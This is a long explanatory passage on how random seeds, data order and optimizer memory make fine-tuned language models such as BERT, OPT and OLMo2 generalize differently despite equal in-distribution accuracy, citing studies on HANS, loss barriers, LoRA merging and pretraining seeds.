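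In MNLI, the shortcut and the rules of English syntax almost always lead to the same answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation in the premise is missing from the hypothesis. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 in the training set, that a model can't get right with either shortcut.

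The same arithmetic shows why the development set did not reveal the difference between models. If it has the same proportions as the training set, the overlap shortcut fails on only about 6 of its 9,815 pairs. Even if one model scored 0% on the swapped sentences and another scored 100%, they could disagree on all six pairs and differ by just 0.06 points on MNLI. A larger development set of the same kind would measure that difference more precisely but would not increase it.

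The training loss is also an average over the whole dataset, so those few pairs barely affect it either. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change can improve) which are about equally good, and that the initialization and data order determine which one a run reaches. They propose using a model with stronger built-in preferences among rules, or training on data that covers more kinds of sentences. There is some evidence for the second remedy, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that models made fewer of these mistakes after training on additional examples similar to those in HANS.

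This recipe tends to produce models that rely on the shortcut, and the seed affects how much each one does. Across the five types of misleading item, the average run scored 28% and the best run scored 55%.

Picking the run with the highest score on the familiar test doesn't help much either. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 BERT models, made from 5 pretraining seeds with 20 fine-tuning seeds each. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so a model's rank on MNLI was almost no help in predicting its rank on HANS. Some of the variation in this experiment comes from pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that, in small models, pretraining can change how a model generalizes without changing its in-distribution accuracy.

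### When runs fall into two groups

If two distinct rules fit a dataset, runs might split into two groups. The 100 BERT models show signs of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research divided them into models that made some use of syntax and models that treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words, with a loss barrier between the two groups. The groups are much easier to see on an artificial task called question formation.

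In English, one way to turn a statement into a question is to move an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Someone who saw only examples like this could infer either of two rules:

- The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause.

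Both rules work here because the first auxiliary is also the main one. They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models (six layers, 72-word vocabulary) on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule works. A model that follows either rule scores 100% on familiar questions, but on the new sentences a model that follows the linear rule scores 0% and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%. Qin and colleagues trained the models from scratch instead of fine-tuning a base model, so the seed determined every starting weight, whereas in the BERT experiment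 it determined only those of the classifier head.

The training data also included a second exercise, in which the model repeated a statement. Some of these statements were center-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does in the example above. They require the model to connect a subject with a verb several words away, but they don't show how to form a question. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions, whichever statements it had practised on. The unfamiliar questions showed that none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no center-embedded statements. Most seeds learned it when all the repeated statements were center-embedded.

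With a mixture of statements, seeds gave different results. Some models never settled on a rule, and their accuracy on the unfamiliar questions kept rising and falling during training. Qin and colleagues measured this by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes:

TV = (1/T) Σ |accuracy at check t − accuracy at check t − 1|

Here T is the number of checks. A run that stays at 100% has a value of 0, and one that alternates between 40% and 60% has a value of 20 points. The stable runs all finished at 0% or 100%, regardless of which mixture they had trained on. Scores in between came from runs that were still fluctuating, so stopping one of these runs a little earlier or later could have given a quite different score.

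The variety of sentence structures also mattered. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues kept all the repeated statements center-embedded and changed only the number of grammatical structures among them. With fewer than 5 structures, the models memorized them and did not learn a general rule. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds. At least in this small setting, the seed mattered most when the data gave mixed or limited evidence for a rule.

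### Why an average can mislead

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the question-formation experiment with 80 seeds for each mixture of statements, again training small models from scratch. When 10% of the repeated statements favored the hierarchical rule, some models scored about 0% on the unfamiliar questions and others between 80% and 100%. The scores still formed two clusters, near 0% and 100%, when the share was 90% or 100%.

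When scores form two clusters, their average can be far from the score of any run. If 56 of 80 runs score 100% and the other 24 score 0%, the mean is 70% and every run is at least 30 points from it. The standard deviation is 46 points, so the usual range of two standard deviations on either side of the mean goes from −22% to 162%. By contrast, the scores of the three-layer models that Zhao and colleagues trained on the 90% mixture formed a single cluster around 70%, because these models were too small to apply either rule consistently. The two sets of runs would have about the same average, but a developer who trained one model would get a score of either 100% or 0% in the first case and about 70% in the second.

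The share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs are more informative to report, but estimating that share takes far more than three runs.

The scoring method can also produce clusters. If an answer counts only when every word is right, a small difference in predictions may determine whether it is marked correct. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss on the test items, which changes smoothly with the probabilities a model assigns to the correct words. The losses also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single cluster.

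The researchers were mainly interested in abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. Above a minimum size, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share of successes grew gradually as the models got larger. But the most common score jumped from low to high as soon as successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

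*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models that learn parity rules, which depend on whether a group of bits has an even or odd number of ones. With groups of four bits, runs with different seeds learned the rule at almost the same point in training. With groups of six, close to the limit of what the models could learn, only one of three runs of an image-style generator succeeded, even with the largest dataset. Some of the differences between seeds were in timing. The GPT-style models began learning anywhere between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, so stopping every run at the same step could make a slow run look like a failed one.

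Zhao and colleagues also tried a method closer to fine-tuning. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 runs again formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the models near 0% must have been failing to give valid answers. The main difference between the clusters was therefore whether a model had relearned the answer format. When the share of MMLU questions exceeded 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

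A model three times as large, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. Its size may explain this, but it also trained for five epochs instead of two. The experiment shows that runs of a pretrained model can split into two clusters when researchers randomize some of its layers. Both models were tested on the same kind of questions they were trained on, so the experiment is not evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

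### Does one unfamiliar test predict another?

If two runs have the same in-distribution accuracy, a developer could compare them on an out-of-distribution test such as HANS. One such test would be enough if models that do well on it also tended to do well on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) looked for this tendency in two families of open models, Meta's OPT (up to 30 billion weights) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 (up to 32 billion). They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on small samples from MNLI or from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on seven other datasets, including HANS.

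Scores on two test sets may rise together only because the model is getting better at the task overall. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same point in training, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A model predicted to score 60% on HANS that actually scored 65% would have a remainder of +5 points. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of test sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than predicted on one set, it tends to do so on the other.

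The correlations between scores on different test sets followed no consistent pattern. Two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Average scores also varied widely between tests. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words where guessing scores 50%.

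These correlations compare different moments within a training run, with three runs per model, so they don't directly show whether a seed that does well on one test will do well on another. Two scores could fluctuate independently during training and still be related across finished models. D'Amour and colleagues compared finished models across seeds and found mostly weak correlations between different out-of-distribution tests. HANS is an extreme example: scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, but no model got more than 4% of the passives right, so even the model that did best on the swapped sentences did badly on the passives.

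A developer therefore needs to test the particular behavior that matters, though the test doesn't always have to be large. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found that 50 out-of-distribution items were enough to tell which checkpoints in a training run generalized well. The standard error on 50 items can be as large as 7 percentage points, but the differences they needed to detect were much larger.

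### Larger models

The same study fine-tuned OPT models on 16 examples and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did badly. When fine-tuned on MNLI, models with 6.7 billion weights or more usually did as well on HANS as on MNLI, or better. Those results come from the checkpoint in each run with the best HANS score. With checkpoints chosen by in-distribution accuracy instead, only the largest models generalized well.

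Scores varied widely across the ten runs for each model size. But each run used a different sample of 16 training examples, so the variation includes the effect of the data. These models also had no random classifier head, because they answered with the words "Yes" and "No" through their existing output layer. The experiment is good evidence that larger models can avoid the overlap shortcut, but it doesn't show how much the seed alone would change the result.

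Boglioni and colleagues' results for their two largest models look much like those of the BERT experiment. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs, each trained on 128 SNLI examples, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | HANS | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion weights | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 49.7 ± 4.1 |
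| OLMo2, 32 billion weights | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 70.9 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |

The runs' scores were almost identical on the familiar test and differed much more on the unfamiliar ones, even though these models are about ninety times the size of BERT-large. The estimates of spread are very rough because there were only three runs, and the runs may have used different samples of training examples. The pattern also depends on the training data. When the OLMo2 model was trained on 128 examples from MNLI instead, the spread was 12.0 points on MNLI and 7.4 on HANS.

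Other large models have given more consistent results. The model that Ren and colleagues trained on mathematics problems varied little between seeds on graduate-level science questions. The BERT models differed on inputs that separate two rules that fit the training data equally well. The science questions are unlike the mathematics training data, but they weren't designed to make that kind of distinction. The Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained show that a large model's behavior can still depend on the seed in a specific way.

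No published study appears to have repeated the 100-BERT experiment with a model of current size. That would require fine-tuning one base model with billions of weights dozens of times on the same data, changing only the seed, and testing each resulting model on items where competing rules give opposite answers. Existing studies of large models either have only a few runs or also change the training examples, so it is unknown how often large fine-tuned models split into groups that follow different rules. HANS may no longer be a suitable test, since larger models seem to distinguish subjects from objects more reliably after very little fine-tuning. A new experiment would need training data that fit more than one rule, where the base model does not already favor one of them.

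## Why do runs that start almost the same end up different?

Two runs of the same recipe end up different only if something moves their weights apart and further training doesn't bring them back together. Data order alone can move the weights apart, and for two training steps a short calculation gives the distance.

### Two steps in two orders

Take two batches of examples, A and B, and one small gradient step on each.

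- θ₀ stands for the starting weights and η for the learning rate.
- L_A and L_B are the losses on the two batches, and g_A and g_B are their gradients at θ₀.
- H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two losses at θ₀. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives: each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. It describes how the loss curves.

A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient of L_B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B subtracts η times that gradient, so the order AB ends at

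θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The same reasoning for the order BA gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both orders and cancel, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that, for smooth losses, the error in this formula is at most a constant times η³. Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket, or commutator.

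A model with a single weight θ shows how the order of training examples changes the result. Let the loss on example A be L_A = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the loss on example B be L_B = (θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. At θ = 0 the gradients are −1 and 2, and the second derivatives are 1 and 2. Starting there with a learning rate of η = 0.1, a gradient step on A followed by one on B moves θ to 0.1 and then to −0.12. Taking the step on B first moves θ to −0.2 and then to −0.08.

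| Order | After the first step | Gradient for the second step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | 2.2 | −0.12 |
| B, then A | −0.20 | −1.2 | −0.08 |

The results differ by −0.04. The formula gives 0.1² × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2), which is also −0.04. The match is exact because each loss has constant curvature.

If neither loss had any curvature, the first step would not change the second gradient, and the order would make no difference. The difference is also zero when A and B are identical. Two random batches from one dataset resemble each other far more than a batch of code resembles a batch of news, so reshuffling one dataset should usually have a smaller effect per swap than reordering two datasets. Because the formula contains η², a learning rate ten times smaller makes the difference a hundred times smaller.

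### The trace of the order in language models

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for this difference in four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each pair of text sources, drawn from collections such as code, news, legal documents and biomedical papers, Sweeney trained one copy of the model on A and then B, and another on B and then A, with one step of plain gradient descent per source. If the formula holds, the difference between the two copies should point in the direction of H_B g_A − H_A g_B, and swapping the copies should reverse the sign. The sign correctly identified which copy had which history in 66 of 72 cases (92%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

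The test requires the base model, both data sources and both trained copies. With only one copy, it worked in 78% of cases for one of the four models and did no better than chance for the other three, so it could not recover the training history of a model found on the internet.

The difference was concentrated in a small share of tokens. In the three models that Sweeney analyzed this way, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the vocabulary accounted for 80% of the predicted effect on average. Random changes to the weights also produce concentrated effects, which weakens this evidence. But the 20 tokens with the largest predicted effects overlapped by 82% to 99% with the top 20 calculated from the measured difference between the trained copies. For random changes of the same size, the overlap was only 35% to 49%. The tokens often fit the sources. For code and legal text, for example, 9 of the top 20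 were digits. When Sweeney trained Qwen-3-4B with much less weight on ten of the predicted tokens, the gap in test loss between the two orders shrank by a median of 32%. Reducing the weight on other tokens of similar frequency had almost no effect.

The trace faded with further training. Sweeney trained both copies on the same additional batches from a third source and measured how much of their difference still lay in the original direction. The median was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. This measurement covers only one direction in weight space, so the two copies may have remained just as far apart in others.

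The same formula can forecast which order is better. If g_E is the gradient of the loss on a third dataset E, the difference in that loss between the two orders is approximately

η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A negative value means that A should come first. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney computed this value without running either order, then ran both to check. With one step per source, the forecast was right 98.1% of the time for instruction data (examples of requests with good answers) and 98.9% for preference data (pairs of answers of which one is better). With 20 steps per source it was right 73.1% and 72.2% of the time. A separate set of trials on Llama models reached 65.3% at 50 steps. The accuracy falls because the formula uses the gradients and curvature at the starting point, which describe the loss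 less and less well as the model moves away.

Sweeney's tests of the trace in the weights and tokens used plain gradient descent and one to eight steps per source. Ordinary fine-tuning runs take hundreds or thousands of steps, and most people use AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm described earlier. Under AdamW, the forecast was right only 57.1% of the time at 20 steps.

### Why order matters more under AdamW

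Adam updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so each batch keeps affecting the updates for several steps after the model processes it. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this memory changes how the effect of data order depends on the learning rate.

In the one-weight example, suppose each step keeps 90% of the previous average, adds 10% of the new gradient and moves the weight by η times the result. After two steps, the first batch's gradient has moved the weight twice, multiplied by 0.10 and then by 0.09, and the second batch's gradient has moved it once, multiplied by 0.10. With the same losses and η = 0.1, the order AB now ends at −0.0012 and BA at −0.0278. The difference, AB minus BA, is +0.0266, of which the memory contributes +0.027 and the curvature only −0.0004. The sign has also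 reversed, because the first batch now has the larger influence.

The contribution of the optimizer's memory of past gradients is proportional to η instead of η², and it exists even when the losses have no curvature. Over a window of 16 steps, the first gradient has 0.815 of its full effect by the end, and the last has 0.100. The rest of the last gradient's effect would come in later steps, so the imbalance is specific to that window, and reshuffling between windows averages out part of it.

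Sweeney trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, at several learning rates (η) to measure how the learning rate affects the difference between data orders. The difference grew as η^1.988 under plain gradient descent and as η^0.998 with a running average added. In another experiment, which started every replay from the same saved state, the variance across orders grew as η^4.00 for plain gradient descent and η^1.83 for AdamW. Theory predicts exponents of 4 and 2 for these variances because variance is a squared quantity.

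In a longer experiment, Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30. Each mixture had 25 runs that differed only in the order of the data.

| Learning rate | Gap between the mixtures' average test losses | SD across shuffles | Single comparisons with the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% |
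| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | 0.0013 (other mixture better) | 0.0042 | 43.7% |

The learning rate rises fourfold down the table, and the standard deviation rises almost in proportion, by a factor of 3.8. An effect that depended on the square of the learning rate would have grown sixteenfold. All the gaps here are tiny, and a larger difference between mixtures would rarely have changed sign.

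Order also affects how well a model fits particular examples. In *Mitigating Training Imbalance in LLM Fine-Tuning via Selective Parameter Merging*, Ju, Ni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs, reshuffling the data for each epoch. At the end of training, examples that came early in the first epoch still had a higher loss than examples that came late in that epoch. Adam's average of recent gradients covers only about ten steps, so it is unlikely to explain a pattern that extends across an epoch.

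### How small differences grow

A single swap of two batches changes the weights very little. Whether that matters depends on what later steps do to the difference, and this again depends on curvature. Suppose that two runs are a small distance δ apart and take a step on the same batch. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, their distance after the step is approximately

(1 − ηh)δ

Where the loss curves upward, as at the bottom of a valley, the curvature h is positive and a small enough step brings the runs closer together. Where it curves downward, as on top of a ridge, h is negative and every step moves them further apart.

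The loss L = ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a peak between them at 0. Suppose one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, both with learning rate η = 0.1. Because the curvature at the peak is −1, the distance between them at first grows by about 10% per step. After 100 steps, the first run is within 1% of 1 and the second is within 1% of −1. Both have a loss of almost zero, so you couldn't tell from the loss that they had reached different solutions.

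Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained a network to a chosen point, made a copy, changed the copy's weights slightly and then trained both on the same batches in the same order. They also removed rounding differences between runs, so only the small change could make the final networks differ.

They used four measures of how far the two networks had diverged:

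- The distance between the two sets of weights.
- The loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other.
- The loss barrier after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible.
- The similarity of the networks' internal activity when they process the same inputs.

The main experiments used a small image classifier that started from random weights. Changing a single weight at the very start of training produced a large barrier at the end. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not reduce the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different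 order.

A longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks the weights) made it more sensitive. Even the best combination that Kwok and colleagues tried did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training. The one-weight example is too simple in predicting exponential growth while the runs are near the ridge, since neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially in the real networks.

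Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Still, earlier and larger changes again led to larger barriers when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several GLUE tasks and OLMo, an open model with billions of weights, on school mathematics problems. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image classifiers but sometimes less stable for the language models. On two of the GLUE tasks, QNLI and RTE, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining (2 million steps) had larger barriers than checkpoints from 20,000 and 200,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the model had become too closely adapted to its pretraining data.

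These experiments probably understate how sensitive ordinary fine-tuning is, because its runs often start from different random values and a different data order disturbs them again at every step. Networks are most sensitive in the early steps, when a badly scaled step can also make a run fail outright, as happened to BERT on small datasets.

### Loss barriers and groups of models

For two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the points on the straight line between them are αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. The height of the barrier is the largest value along the line of

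L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one model to the other. In the example with two valleys, the line from −1 to 1 crosses the ridge at 0, where the loss is ¼, so the barrier is ¼. Two models with no barrier between them are called linearly connected.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text models fine-tuned from one base model are not always linearly connected, although earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that such models always are. They took the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI, which varied widely in accuracy on HANS, and measured the loss at regular points on the line between every pair. They then sorted the models into two groups using the height of the highest barrier on any part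 of each line.

Juneja and colleagues sorted the models using only their loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, but the groups also performed differently on HANS. The researchers repeated the procedure on models trained to recognize duplicate questions (QQP) and tested those on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with reordered words.

| Test | Larger group, mean and SD | Smaller group, mean and SD |
|---|---|---|
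| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| HANS items on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy | 30.1 ± 11.0 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |
| QQP, F1 score | 87.9 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.2 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.4 |

On MNLI, the smaller group consisted of the 12 bag-of-words models mentioned earlier, none of which got more than about 16% of these HANS items right. The larger group's partial use of syntax helped on these items but led to a different mistake. A model that recognizes clauses can treat a sentence as entailing every clause inside it, and so wrongly predict that "If the doctor left, the judge slept" entails "The doctor left." The smaller group tended to make this mistake less often. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the groups as having different strategies, not just different quality.

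Group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy across the 100 models, calculated from the means and standard deviations in the table. The rest is variation within the groups, mostly the larger one, where the standard deviation is 11 points. The evidence for distinct strategies is weaker on QQP, where the groups differ by only 1.2 points on the unfamiliar test and are easier to tell apart on the familiar one. On CoLA, the grammar task, a barrier separated only one of the 48 models from the others, and that model had the best score on unfamiliar sentences.

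Models rarely moved from one group to the other late in training. Juneja and colleagues found that QQP models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those well inside either group moved closer to its center. Longer training would not have brought all the runs together. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that early disturbances matter most.

The random classifier head appears to contribute to the split. Juneja and colleagues trained only the head at first, then the whole model. The loss for the head alone has a single valley, so different seeds should reach nearly the same head before the rest of the network starts to change. The barriers became much smaller and the clear division into groups disappeared, although HANS accuracy shifted only slightly.

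The RoBERTa models, which have the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, did not divide into clear groups either, and they did better on HANS. Yet the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models, so barriers of that size can exist without two recognizable strategies.

### What barriers and distances do not prove

A barrier between two trained models means that the models on the line between them are bad, but the two trained models can still behave the same. For example, a network might add the outputs of two neurons, each of which multiplies the input x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x, and with weights of −1 and 1 it does the same. Halfway between these two networks, both weights are 0 and the output is 0 for every input, so the barrier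 is high.

Swapped neurons are probably not the main cause of barriers in fine-tuning, because all runs inherit the same neurons from the base model. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons of their BERT models, the best match left every neuron in place. But since swapped neurons can create a barrier between models that behave the same, researchers still have to check a barrier against a test of behavior, as Juneja and colleagues did with HANS.

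Two runs can also behave differently when there is no barrier between them. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a small model that answers multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy dipped by only 0.7 points along the line between the weights from two seeds. Models trained with different seeds of the same recipe still gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions. The loss averages over all questions, so it can stay low along the whole line while individual answers change.

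The separation into valleys also depends on taking a straight line between models. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two groups of BERT models along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Many models on these paths did badly on HANS. Models with different behavior can therefore belong to one connected region of low loss.

Distance between weights is an even poorer guide, especially with LoRA. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), a study of models that predict brain activity, compared LoRA runs with 15 different seeds. The weight changes from two seeds were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.026 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), but the changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.934 between seeds. This happens because LoRA's random matrix A, which changes little during training, confines each seed's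 weight changes to different directions, even when those changes have the same effect.

Kwok and colleagues report a similar mismatch in fully fine-tuned language models. Distance and barrier height had little or no correlation in BERT and the other language models, whereas image classifiers that were further apart had higher barriers between them.

### Merging runs from different seeds

Combining runs that differ by chance might cancel some of the random variation. The simplest method is to average their weights, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This can work only if the average lies in a region of low loss. In the example with two valleys, averaging 1 and −1 gives 0, the top of the ridge. Juneja and colleagues suggest that such barriers may explain why averaging has been less successful for text classifiers than for image classifiers.

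LoRA adds a complication. Averaging the small matrices of two runs separately and then multiplying them gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine one run's B with the other's A, a pairing that neither run trained. Each run's own change also shrinks to a quarter of its size. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ instead avoids the mixed terms, though the result may need up to twice the rank.

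Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA runs trained on the same task with different seeds often have complementary strengths. Their method, *SeedLoRA*, merges such runs. According to the lay summary, it first identifies and keeps what the runs strongly agree on, then uses a shared space to combine the parts that differ. The merged models did better than single LoRA runs and earlier merging methods on mathematics, programming and general instructions. Full fine-tuning usually beats LoRA on difficult tasks. The abstract reports that merging substantially narrows this gap, but the lay summary describes the merged models as matching or exceeding full fine-tuning.

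Ju and colleagues merged Llama-2-7B models trained on the same data in different orders. In the merged model, an example's loss no longer depended on its place in the first epoch. Averaging their weights raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41.3% to 44.4%. A second method, which takes each weight from one randomly chosen run and draws again if that run left the weight unchanged, raised it to 45.3%. Over five tests, accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points with averaging and 2.0 with the second method. Some of the individual changes are too small to interpret. On the programming test HumanEval, which has 164 problems, averaging lowered the score by 0.6 points, or one problem, and the second method raised it by 1.2 points, or two problems.

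Khan and colleagues found no clear benefit in accuracy from averaging four seeds of their multiple-choice model, which changed accuracy by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.3). The merged model did act as a compromise between runs. Two single runs disagreed on 9.5% of the questions, while their average disagreed with each of them on only 5.2%. The study on brain activity averaged the runs' predictions instead and also found almost no gain, because the predictions were already nearly the same.

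The results are compatible if the gain depends on how much the runs' errors differ. Averaging can cancel mistakes that only some runs make, but not mistakes that every run makes, such as the failure of all 100 BERT models on passive sentences. It also doesn't remove chance entirely, because a merged model depends on which runs went into it. Khan and colleagues also merged four models, each with a different specialized skill, and measured how much of each model's gain in its skill survived. Replacing one of the four with a run of the same recipe from another seed changed the average share that survived by up to 8 percentage points.

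## Does the seed matter more in pretraining or in fine-tuning?

Most of the experiments described so far repeated the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained, for example, all started from a single released copy of BERT-base. With another pretraining seed, Google would have released different weights, and those 100 runs cannot show how much the results would have changed. The seed also determines more in pretraining, because every weight starts at a random value.

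### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. They counted how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer. Two models fine-tuned from the same copy differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while two from different copies differ in both seeds. The table shows the paper's agreement rates converted to disagreement rates.

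| Test | Disagreement, same copy | Disagreement, different copies | Share of variance from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| SST-2 | 2.9% | 4.4% | 34% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS items on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. How often two runs disagree on a question is proportional to the variance of the answer, so the same-copy rate measures the variance due to fine-tuning and the different-copy rate measures the total variance. On the HANS items, fine-tuning accounts for 11.7/18.1, or 65%, of the variance, and pretraining accounts for the rest.

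By this count, the fine-tuning seed mattered more on every task in the table. But the count treats each answer separately, and a test score changes mainly when many answers change together. This happens when a copy of BERT tends to use the shortcut. Accuracy on these HANS items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias. They attached a small network to each copy and trained it to identify whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the gender the model associates with an occupation and that occupation's actual gender balance in the United States. Accuracy was about the same for every copy (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. When each copy's score was averaged over five training runs, the averages were 0.45 ± 0.11. Their spread would have been 0.05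 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. But this comparison favors the pretraining seed, because BERT's own weights stayed fixed while the small network trained.

### A lottery among 278 small models

Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park found a larger role for the pretraining seed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the study of small models mentioned earlier. Their models learn about an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. The training text consists of seven kinds of geometric statement, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities. The text never gives any city's position, so a model has to infer the positions from the relations between cities.

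Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer model 278 times, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights and the data order. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to take four cities and give the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counts as correct. Each fine-tuning question uses cities that are either all in the Americas or all outside them. The generalization test mixes the two regions, so a model needs to represent both on a single map.

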